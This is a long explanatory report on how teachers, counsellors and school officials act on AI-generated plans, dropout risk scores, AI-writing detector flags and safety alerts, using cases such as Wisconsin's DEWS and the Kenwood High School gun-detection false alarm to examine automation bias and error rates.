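
Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, read the plans for the Black-coded names one by one and thought they were "pretty good". He noticed the differences only after comparing the whole sample with the plans for white-coded names.

Suppose two boys, Connor and Darnell, are in different classes. Both struggle with reading and have started shoving classmates. The AI's plan for Connor is to offer him a short break when he gets upset and to praise him often. Its plan for Darnell is to respond at once to every shove and to praise him when he follows the rules. Each teacher finds the plan for their own student sensible and approves it. Neither plan contains a mistake, but the difference between them is unfair, and neither teacher can see that because each has read only one plan.

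A teacher who saw both plans would learn very little from that one pair about whether the names caused the difference. Real students differ, so she could easily attribute the difference to the boys themselves. Chatbots also vary their answers to the same question, so the difference might be chance. Suppose the AI suggests a calming break in 70% of plans for white-coded names and 50% of plans for Black-coded names. She would see a break for Connor and none for Darnell in 35% of such pairs (0.7 × 0.5). If the AI ignored names and suggested a break 60% of the time, she would still see the same result in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4).

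With 50 plans in each group, the typical result would be 35 breaks against 25, which is barely statistically significant. A second test of the same size would fail to reach significance nearly half the time. Google and MagicSchool both said that they could not reproduce the findings, but for a disparity like the invented one, a failed repetition with 100 plans would be weak evidence against it. A single positive test of that size is also limited evidence, so a larger public test would be more useful than either side's assurance. Although Google said it could not reproduce the findings, it switched off the Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool, which advertises its tool as "unbiased", said that it already tells users to leave out students' names.

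The error measures introduced earlier also miss this disparity, because no single output is wrong. A teacher could score perfectly on both over-reliance and under-reliance and still pass all of it along. Only someone who can compare many plans, such as the company or the school district, can find it.

Something similar can happen to one student over time. Torney gave Prothero the example of software that rewrites texts at an easier reading level. An easier text may be a reasonable choice for a struggling reader on any given day, but if the teacher makes that choice every day for a year, the student never practises on grade-level texts. Torney thought new teachers were more likely to miss this.

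Common Sense Media (2025) rated AI teacher assistants a "moderate risk" overall and called them "invisible influencers" on what students learn. It told schools to review all generated material before using it, but to avoid AI altogether for behaviour plans and individualized education programs. Avoiding AI for these plans does more to address group disparities than reviewing its output.

### What happened when schools gave teachers an AI assistant

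If teachers reliably fixed or threw out poor material, giving them an AI assistant should not harm their students. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (released in June 2026), tested this in a ten-week trial in spring 2025 at a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. Some teachers were randomly assigned to receive an assistant built on GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum, while the others carried on as usual. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports a sample of 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools, and adds that some teachers with the assistant also got weekly reminders about their usage.

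| Outcome | Effect of giving teachers the assistant |
|---|---|
| Students' intrinsic motivation | Down 0.11 standard deviations |
| Exam scores, all students | No significant change |
| Exam scores, students of lower-performing teachers | Down 0.129 standard deviations |
| Confidence, students of lower-performing teachers | Down 0.183 standard deviations |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.129 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 45th percentile. The exams were standardised and marked outside the schools, so the teachers' grading cannot explain the result. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm. Motivation fell more where teachers had already been using AI heavily.

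The weaker teachers may have accepted bad material without checking it. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that Sungu suspects stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft, while weaker ones are more likely to use it unchanged.

The usage logs partly support this. About two-thirds of conversations were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and the median conversation contained only two teacher prompts. A November 2026 Stanford evidence review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues therefore describes teachers as accepting the materials with minimal revision. But a short conversation shows only that the teacher did little revising in the chat. A teacher who asks for a worksheet and then spends half an hour rewriting it in a word processor leaves the same log as one who prints it immediately. The researchers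 did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so nobody knows how many were faulty or how many of the faults reached students.

The trial establishes only an effect of access to this particular assistant. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, which blurs the comparison. Walker and colleagues caution that the study does not show that light revision caused the harm.

The materials may instead have been correct but dull. Sungu himself suggests that teachers who use them lose their "personal voice". In that case, a teacher could find no errors in the worksheets and still bore the class. The researchers also classed teachers as "lower-performing" based on the marks their students had earned before the trial. These teachers may be weaker at judging AI output, or they may teach students who need more help than generic materials provide.

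Walker and colleagues cite two studies with more favourable results. In an English study, AI used mainly to write questions and quizzes cut preparation time with no detected loss in the quality of lesson plans. In an American trial, tutors received expert-like suggestions during their sessions, and the less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most, the reverse of the Turkish pattern. A specific suggestion about what to write to a student next may be easier to judge than a whole set of lecture notes. Sungu described the difficulty from his own university teaching in *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, FutureEd's version of Barshay's column. He said the first output "just looks great", and he finds that the examples and numbers make no sense only when he works through it.

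### AI-drafted special education plans

Surveys, including the one by Laird and colleagues, show that many special education teachers use AI for individualized education programs (IEPs). Chalkbeat mentions a RAND survey in which teachers reported using AI to develop IEP goals and to think of ways to accommodate students with disabilities. These surveys don't show whether the finished plans were good.

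Product tests show that AI-written drafts can be faulty. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used the schools version of Gemini to produce IEP drafts, notices removing students from school, and manifestation determinations, which are formal decisions on whether a student's misconduct stemmed from a disability. Many of the documents had "significant accuracy and policy issues". This finding doesn't give an error rate, and the testers judged the software's output before any teacher had edited it.

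Neither kind of evidence shows how many faults remain in signed plans. To find out, researchers would have to compare AI drafts with the final versions and the students' records, which they do not appear to have done. The number could be low because an IEP goes to a team that includes the student's parents, or high because the drafts look finished. Torney called them misleadingly polished, and Government Technology reports Common Sense Media's concern that inaccurate plans that look professional could cause legal or educational harm.

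Reading an AI-written support plan carefully is not enough to find everything wrong with it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* explains that these plans require information gathered from many sources over a long time, while the AI has only what someone gave it. Suppose a teacher enters a student's latest test scores and gets a clear, well-organised plan that recommends extra time in exams. If the student had extra time last year and it made no difference, the plan repeats a failed measure, even though every sentence in it may be accurate. A colleague who has only the draft cannot catch this, but a parent or teacher who remembers last year can point it out at the meeting.

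## What do schools do with dropout risk scores?

Many schools look at the scores, but researchers know very little about how often a score changes who gets help. The best-documented case is Wisconsin, which scored middle school students for about a decade.

A risk score is harder to check than a grade or a support plan. If software gives a 13-year-old a 70% chance of graduating on time, the counsellor has to wait about five years to find out whether the student does. Even then, the counsellor can't tell from one student's outcome whether 70% was the right estimate.

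### How Wisconsin turned records into labels

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015), a presentation from the regional education research centre REL Midwest, reports that DEWS covered 225,000 students in grades 6 to 9.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the system's main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025), the largest evaluation of DEWS, reports that the system also used the student's school and demographic details, including race, gender and family income.

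Statistical models identified patterns in the records of earlier students. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, was trained on the records of students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the state already knew which of them had graduated. It gave each current student a score from 0 to 100 for their estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school.

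DEWS turned the score into a label by adding and subtracting a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and comparing the resulting range with a threshold of 78.5. The last two columns of the table come from Perdomo and colleagues.

| Label | Rule | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | Score plus margin is below 78.5 | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | The range includes 78.5 | 6% | 83% |
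| Low risk (green) | Score minus margin is above 78.5 | About 83% | Nearly 97% |

With a threshold of 78.5 and a margin of 3, a score of 75 was red, 77 was yellow and 82 was green. The department chose that threshold to balance the number of students in each category. Schools could set their own, but where they kept the state's, it determined which students were marked red before any counsellor had looked at them.

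### Who received the labels, and with what training?

School and district staff could see Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scores on a secure website, which the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction updated twice a year. The main users were high school counsellors, who used the scores to decide which incoming ninth-graders to help first. The department recommended starting with students labelled red but did not require it. It called DEWS a "starting point for inquiry", and one of its fact sheets compared the system to a car's "check engine" light.

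The department offered training, but many educators seem to have had little. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) describes an action guide and professional development sessions around the state. Knowles was an analyst at the department, so the paper is partly an insider's account, but it is fairly critical. It concludes that such a system can often do no more than reach administrators, and that anything further depends on the school.

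Educators gave a harsher account to The Markup, a technology news outlet. In its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), principals and superintendents say they received little training in how DEWS made its predictions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said Sara Croney, a district superintendent. The action guide did not mention that race, gender and family income were key inputs.

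Estimates of how many districts used the scores also differ. The Markup's informal survey got replies from 80 of more than 400 districts, and 38% of those 80 said they used DEWS, though they may not have been typical. Website logs from 2018 to 2021 show that about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. A district could download every score in one visit, so a login doesn't show that a counsellor read them.

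### Mostly right overall, mostly wrong about flagged students

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that it still sorted students accurately by risk, and both findings can be true.

Suppose a school has 1,000 students, of whom 100 will not graduate on time. Software flags 200 students and is right about 52 of them.

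| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 148 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 752 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 52 + 752 = 804 students correctly, or 80%. But 148 of its 200 flags, or 74%, are false positives. Software that never flagged anybody would do better overall, classifying 90% of students correctly.

The flags are still informative. Of the 200 flagged students, 52 (26%) will not graduate on time, compared with 48 (6%) of the other 800. A counsellor with time to see 200 students would reach 52 of the 100 who will not graduate on time by using the list, and about 20 by picking at random.

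Many flags are false because most students graduate. The software flags 52% of the students who will not graduate and only 16% of those who will, but the second group is nine times as large. If the software kept those two rates in a school where 300 of 1,000 students will not graduate, about 42% of its flags would be false, compared with about 94% in a school where only 20 of 1,000 will not graduate. A principal who hears that a system worked well in another district also needs to know that district's graduation rate.

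Whether a school is wrong to follow such a flag depends on what it does next. If a counsellor responds to each flag with a ten-minute conversation, the conversations with the 148 false positives take about 25 hours and do little harm. If she concludes that all 200 students will drop out, she is wrong about most of them. The Markup reported that middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A prediction about graduation is weak grounds for putting a student in such a programme.

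The 48 students without a flag are potential omission errors. Wisconsin had many such students because the green group was large. By a rough calculation from the DEWS figures, at least 3 of every 100 students had a red label and did not graduate on time, and about 2.5 had a green label and also did not graduate on time. Students with too little data got no score, and the department warned schools not to treat a missing score as a sign of low risk.

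### Were the scores themselves misleading?

Calling a red DEWS label "wrong" because the student graduated is a little unfair. The label meant an estimated chance of graduating below 78.5%, so even perfect estimates would put red labels on many students who went on to graduate. Some may also have graduated because the label led schools to help them.

But the scores did exaggerate the risk. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of very similar students had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that about 80% of non-White students with scores near 60 graduated on time. White students with scores of only about 35 graduated at the same rate. A counsellor who followed the official explanation would have been too pessimistic about both groups.

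This difference also affects who gets help first. A White student with a score of 35 and a non-White student with a score of 60 had about the same chance of graduating, and both had a red label. A counsellor working up from the lowest score would reach the White student first. This could happen even though the scores were closer to the truth for non-White students.

The Markup reported a different disparity, that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students. This fits the evaluation if it means that Black and Hispanic students who graduated were more likely than White graduates to have had a red label, since low scores are more common in groups with lower graduation rates. But the article's wording suggests that red-labelled Black and Hispanic students were more likely to graduate than red-labelled White students. That is hard to reconcile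 with the evaluation, because White students graduated more often than non-White students at any given score.

### Did the labels shape first impressions?

The Markup concluded that DEWS "may be negatively influencing how educators perceive students of color". This is plausible, especially because high schools used the scores for incoming students. A counsellor could see a student's red label before they had met, then anchor on it when forming a first impression.

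The evidence for this is thin, though. Students told The Markup that the labels were stigmatising and discouraging, but some of them had not known that DEWS existed, so they were reacting to the idea of a label. Staff in the Cudahy district also hadn't known about the predictions, and wrote that counsellors were "excited about this resource". After reading The Markup's findings, their superintendent replied, "That certainly changes my perspective!!" This shows that staff may readily welcome a tool before they know its error rate, but not how they would have treated a student with a red label. To test that, researchers would have to show counsellors identical student records with different labels.

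The department rejected the charge of racism. Its spokesperson called DEWS "math that reflects our systems" and said The Markup had misunderstood how it worked, but did not explain what The Markup had gotten wrong. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin in May 2023, the department said the predictions were meant to direct support to students who might need it.

### Did a red label help students graduate?

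The red label may have helped students a little or not at all. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cutoff for a red label, a method called regression discontinuity. A student whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets a red label and one at 78.6 gets a yellow one, although the two are practically identical. If students just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it, the label is probably the reason.

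The figures below come from the paper's 2023 preprint and cover districts that logged in at least once a year. The conclusions in the published abstract are the same.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Green to yellow | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 5 points would be valuable, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate is based on only 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff. When the researchers included students within two points, the estimated gain from a red label fell to 2.4 points, and the interval again included zero.

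This study did not establish that DEWS's red label affects graduation rates. Its results are compatible with no gain, a gain of 11 points or a small loss. The Markup therefore overstated the finding when it wrote in its summary, before the research was published, that DEWS "has had no effect on graduation rates" for students with that label. Five months later, García Mathewson wrote more accurately for the same outlet, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that the label "may not have helped students at all".

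### What can graduation rates reveal about deference?

We can learn very little about how schools use dropout risk labels from finding that the labels have no effect on graduation, because the effect could be zero whether staff ignore them or follow them. Suppose a counsellor at one school never opens the list, while a counsellor at another calls in every student with a red label but can offer only a pep talk, which makes no difference. The label has no effect on graduation in either school, even though the second counsellor followed it every time.

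A third counsellor might ignore the colours and help students in order of score, starting with the lowest. She would treat students just above and just below the cutoff almost identically, so comparing them would show no effect, even if she trusted the scores completely and her help worked.

A definite gain in graduation rates would have been more informative, since a label can hardly raise them unless somebody acts on it. To measure deference directly, researchers would need records of who received help. If students just below the cutoff got tutoring far more often than those just above it, staff were following the label. The evaluation tracked graduation instead, and it calls for closer study of educators at work.

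The little evidence on how schools respond to the scores is mixed. Clune and Knowles report that schools made their own lists of students at risk. These did not always match the DEWS list, and many schools paid attention to the differences. Staff with their own list have something to check the software against, but nobody recorded which list schools followed when the two disagreed, or which was right. The paper also cites an unpublished study of middle school principals, which found that the link between DEWS and actual help for students was weaker than it could be.

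A lack of money may have been part of the problem. According to The Markup, the department asked in 2011 for $20 million for grants to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker cut that money from the budget, and the department turned to DEWS. Even with an accurate list of at-risk students, a counsellor who has no tutors to assign can follow every label and still do little to help them.

### Could school-level data do the same job?

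Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores to direct help. They built one model that used all the data, including each student's attendance and test results, and another that used only facts about the student's school and district. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-level model rated most at risk.

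The researchers consider this gap unimportant because they assume that help raises the chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points for every student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. If help adds 5 points, helping 100 students from either list produces 5 extra graduates.

The assumption is open to question, because help can change the outcome only for students who would otherwise not graduate. The full model's list has 39 such students in every 100, and the school-level list has 32. If help gets one in ten of them to graduate, using individual data would produce 3.9 extra graduates per 100 students instead of 3.2, or about a fifth more. But students on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, and the researchers suggest that they might respond better to help.

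The researchers acknowledge that school-level targeting passes over struggling students in successful schools, but it needs no sensitive records and can direct money to smaller classes or better buildings. It would also remove the personal label that a counsellor might defer to. The argument for it depends on segregation in Wisconsin, where five of the more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming that the argument holds in places like New York City.

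### How staff elsewhere respond

Randomised trials have tested whether early warning systems help, but not how staff respond to a wrong score. Perdomo and colleagues summarise two. The US Department of Education ran the first in 73 schools in three Midwestern states and randomly assigned about half of them to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. They had also struggled to put the system into practice. The second trial followed 41 schools for two years and led to similar conclusions.

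*Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) reports interviews with staff at 15 schools and a survey of the system's users. The survey found that 48% of schools with the system did not use its data in most of their decisions about preventing dropout, and 39% did not use any data when deciding how to help students. Only about 35 people answered the survey. Clausen works for the state agency that built the system, but the agency has little reason to exaggerate how often schools ignore the system.

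A school that never looks at the scores rejects good and bad ones alike, which is different from under-reliance. In schools that used the system less, the results rarely reached anyone other than the principal and the counsellor, so teachers who knew the students had no chance to correct a score.

Some heavy users read the flags critically. Montana marks a student as "at risk" when the estimated chance of dropping out passes 15%, and as "extremely at risk" at 35%. Many principals knew that the "at risk" group contained many false positives, but they considered it almost certain that "extremely at risk" students needed intense support to graduate. They may have read too much into the second label, because a student with a 36% estimated chance of dropping out is still more likely than not to stay in school.

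Some schools scored only the students they were already worried about, so the scores could confirm or weaken a suspicion but could not identify students everyone had overlooked.

Montana students with a dropout risk score were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable students without one. Clausen and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the system, because schools chose whether to use it and sometimes chose which students to score.

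### Is DEWS still running?

DEWS has been offline since 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction described this as a pause to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff", and told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropout. The letter did not mention false alarms or race. In August 2026 the department's website still carried a notice that the data was unavailable and the system's future was under evaluation.

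Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate then rose to 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted the current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Most students who graduated on time in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still producing scores, so the increase doesn't show that schools do better without it.

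## What happens when software flags cheating or danger?

Staff reject many of these flags, but by then a flag may already have harmed a student. One university took six months to clear a nursing student of using AI to cheat. In Maryland, police pointed guns at a teenager over an alert that safety staff had cancelled about 15 minutes earlier.

Automation bias may explain some of these cases, but educators also act on wrong flags for other reasons. The correction may never reach them, the law may require them to call the police, or they may decide they can't ignore even a small chance of a shooting. Training staff to be more sceptical of software would do little about these problems.

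### What does an AI-writing detector detect?

An AI detector estimates whether a language model contributed to a text, or how much. In 2023 Turnitin, a program that many universities use to check for plagiarism, added a detector that gives a percentage and highlights suspect passages. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, staff there can see both but students cannot. Two other detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, sort texts into categories such as "AI", "mixed" and "human".

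The teacher or lecturer normally sees the result first and decides whether to pursue it. The University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a score estimates whether AI-assisted writing is present, not whether the student broke a rule. A student who had permission to use AI can get the same score as one who cheated.

The leading detectors now make few mistakes on text that a person wrote without help. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that one detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts (0.02%). It was much worse at catching AI, labelling between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field.

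*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on real application essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI." But GPTZero's false positives became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results. A teacher who treats any hint of AI as a flag is using a much less reliable test than one who acts only on a confident "AI" label.

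Light AI editing causes more trouble. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts with light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of the rewrites that the detectors had labelled as AI got past them after being reworded to disguise the AI text. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy her grammar may be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and then disguises the result.

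Suppose 500 students hand in essays. 400 wrote theirs alone, and 100 used AI only to correct their English, which the teacher allows. At Pangram's rates, the first group would probably produce no flags at all (400 × 0.0002 = 0.08), while the second would produce between 64 and 80. The software would be right that AI had touched those essays, and the teacher would be wrong to treat them as cheating. (The rates come from research abstracts, so they may not hold for schoolwork.)

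### Did Australian Catholic University treat the score as proof?

The best-documented misconduct cases come from universities rather than schools, although about half the American schoolteachers who have tried detectors rely on them at least a little. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes internal documents showing nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at Australian Catholic University (ACU) in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated".

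It also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, or roughly 1,500 cases if the leaked total is right. The number of false accusations could be higher or lower, since some students whose cases it dismissed may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some it found guilty may have been innocent.

Australian Catholic University's written guidance never treated Turnitin's AI detection score as proof of misconduct. In May 2023, *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* advised staff to look for other signs of AI and to take extreme care with scores below 20%. Later guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, allowed staff to use the score as an initial flag but not as the only evidence for an allegation. In August 2024, the university told staff that its integrity team would dismiss any case that lacked further evidence.

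Bergin obtained emails and documents indicating that, in practice, the university regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. One paramedic student, whose report attributed 84% of an essay to AI, asked for more evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

Tania Broadley, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, said it had immediately dismissed every case in which the detector's score was the only evidence. Both accounts may be partly true, because a lecturer could refer a student on the score alone and the integrity team could later dismiss the case. But the students Bergin interviewed had waited months to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

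During those months, the students had to show they were innocent. Integrity officers asked them for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had since ended. The nursing student's transcript carried the words "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this contributed to her missing out on a graduate position. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* instead places the burden of proof on the university, and does not accept a detector score or a marker's instinct as credible evidence by itself.

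Automation bias would explain why staff might believe a score over a student's notes, but staff shortages could produce the same record. The university blamed delays on the volume of referrals and a lack of staff. An overworked lecturer may refer a doubtful case without believing the score, knowing that somebody else will investigate it.

Australian Catholic University (2025) announced that it would pilot turning the detector off from 17 March 2025. According to Bergin, the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year and dropped it after finding it ineffective. Students were still complaining online about AI accusations that September, so suspicion continued after the detector was turned off.

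### Does requiring other evidence solve the problem?

Checking a flag against other evidence helps only if the reviewer weighs that evidence independently, which is difficult after seeing a high score. Australian Catholic University's list of other signs of AI use included repetitive material, short editing times and an absence of typing errors. Many honest students hand in work with one of these features. A lecturer who has just seen a score of 84% could easily find one of them and count it as confirmation.

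Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a possible case of automation bias in England. A student told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The higher education ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The panel may have anchored on the flag or simply misunderstood the answer.

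The University of Melbourne also bars staff from making an allegation on the detector's report alone. Farrago, its student newspaper, interviewed students, tutors and student advocates who suggested that, in practice, staff often don't clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

An appeal adds little protection if the person who made the original decision also reviews it. According to Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a professor's Turnitin check at Adelphi University in New York gave a student's essay an AI score of 100%. The student lost at a hearing and again on appeal. The administrator who made the original decision also handled the appeal, according to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*. In January 2026 a judge ordered Adelphi to clear the student's record and called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Newsday reports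 that Adelphi relied only partly on the detector, so the case does not show that the score alone persuaded anyone.

An accusation can harm a student even if it is not upheld. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a 2026 study of 22 accused students, more than half of whom reported extremely severe anxiety. The sample was small, and the most distressed students may have been the most willing to take part.

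### What happens to alerts from students' accounts?

Companies such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Systems sell software that scans what students write and store on school accounts, and alerts school officials to possible self-harm, violence or nudity. The officials then decide whether to dismiss the alert, speak to the student or involve the family or the police.

An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts set off by homework. Few other districts have comparable public figures, because the companies don't publish their false-alarm rates.

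Like an acceptance rate, this figure does not show whether staff were right, even though it appears to show the opposite of automation bias. It also leaves out what staff had to do before deciding that an alert was a non-issue.

When reviewers cannot tell why the software raised an alert, they have to find out some other way, sometimes by questioning students. Lawrence administrators called nearly an entire photography class to the principal's office over pictures that Gaggle had labelled as nudity. According to the digital rights group EFF, they asked the students to explain the photographs because the software gave no explanation. The students all said that none of their pictures contained nudity.

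Another Lawrence student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB's summary of the investigation. She and other students have sued the district. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* quotes their claim that the district conducts "drag-net searches" of students under no suspicion.

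Some officials have less freedom to dismiss an alert. Futurism reports that Tennessee and Florida require schools to tell the police about any hint of violence from a student. A principal there may be sure that a message is a joke and still have to report it. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after her offensive joke to classmates set off her school's monitoring software, according to Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. It is unclear from the arrest alone whether anyone at the school believed she was dangerous.

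In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years, and Futurism reports that authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalised at least 72 young people as a result, roughly one for every seven students flagged. Some of those interventions may have saved a life, and others may have traumatised a student who was never at risk. The total doesn't show how many did either, or whether staff acted because they trusted the software or because the law required it.

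### Why did police come to Kenwood High School?

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Safety staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and reported it, so police came.

Some camera systems analyse live video and send an alert when they detect what looks like a weapon. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school districts used them. The systems can detect only weapons that are visible to the camera, and alerts for harmless objects are "not uncommon", so a person has to verify each alert. Districts reported that training for weapon-detection systems took between an hour and a day.

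Baltimore County uses a system called Omnilert. Trained staff in the district's safety office validate or cancel each alert, and notify the police if they validate it. Principals receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only for their information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline for the evening of 20 October:

| Time | What happened |
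|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

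Officers drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a lift home after football practice. They found no weapon.

The official reviewers rejected the software's alert within two minutes rather than deferring to it. The principal's part is harder to judge. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general's office concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

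The principal enlarged the picture and tried to reach a colleague, so this wasn't blind acceptance of an alert. The principal may still have given the software's claim more weight than the picture justified, but the published findings do not establish what the principal thought the picture showed. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers thought it looked more like a bag. However, they reached that conclusion after searching Allen and finding no gun, which was information the principal didn't have.

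The clearest failure was in communication. One of the three trained reviewers who had already cancelled the alert worked with the police department, yet its officers still went to the school in response to a report of a person with a weapon.

Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety explains that districts send alerts to several people so that a real one does not go unnoticed. But each extra recipient might also miss the cancellation and call for help. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is about 5% with five recipients (1 − 0.99⁵) and 14% with fifteen (1 − 0.99¹⁵).

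The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said administrators had received in-person training before it activated the system, but investigators could not confirm this because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators that November.

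Allen's family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, noting that the software looks at objects and does not consider race. That does not rule out bias, because software can make more mistakes with one group even when race is not an input. Checking for bias would require comparing false alerts across many students, as with the behaviour plans that looked fair when read individually.

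In November 2026 four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and others (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). They alleged that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a written procedure, and its reviewers reached the right answer. The procedure's weak point was that a principal received the alert but had no role in reviewing it.

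### When is it right to act on a doubtful alert?

A principal can think an alert is probably false and still be right to respond. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a response would cause if it is not. Responding does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If failing to respond to a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending police to a false alarm, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a gun is above about 0.1%. A principal who calls the police for this reason is being cautious about a rare disaster, though she may look as if she trusts the software too much.

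The argument depends on using all the available evidence. The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's thousands of alerts required a call to the police. Suppose that 0.5% of alerts are real, and that human reviewers cancel 99% of the false ones but mistakenly cancel 5% of the real ones. Out of 100,000 alerts, they would cancel 98,505 false ones and 25 real ones. A cancelled alert would then have about a 0.025% chance of being real, well below the threshold. On these invented numbers, a principal should call the police unless they have seen that the alert was cancelled.

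Supporters can point to some successes. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a detection system in one district identified six real firearms. In the Kenwood statement, county councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped "prevent bad outcomes", though the statement gives no details. Speed is part of the appeal of account monitoring. UNB quotes a Florida student who said classmates who typed threats on school computers were gone within minutes. It also quotes a Lightspeed executive who said the software lets schools be "proactive rather than punitive".

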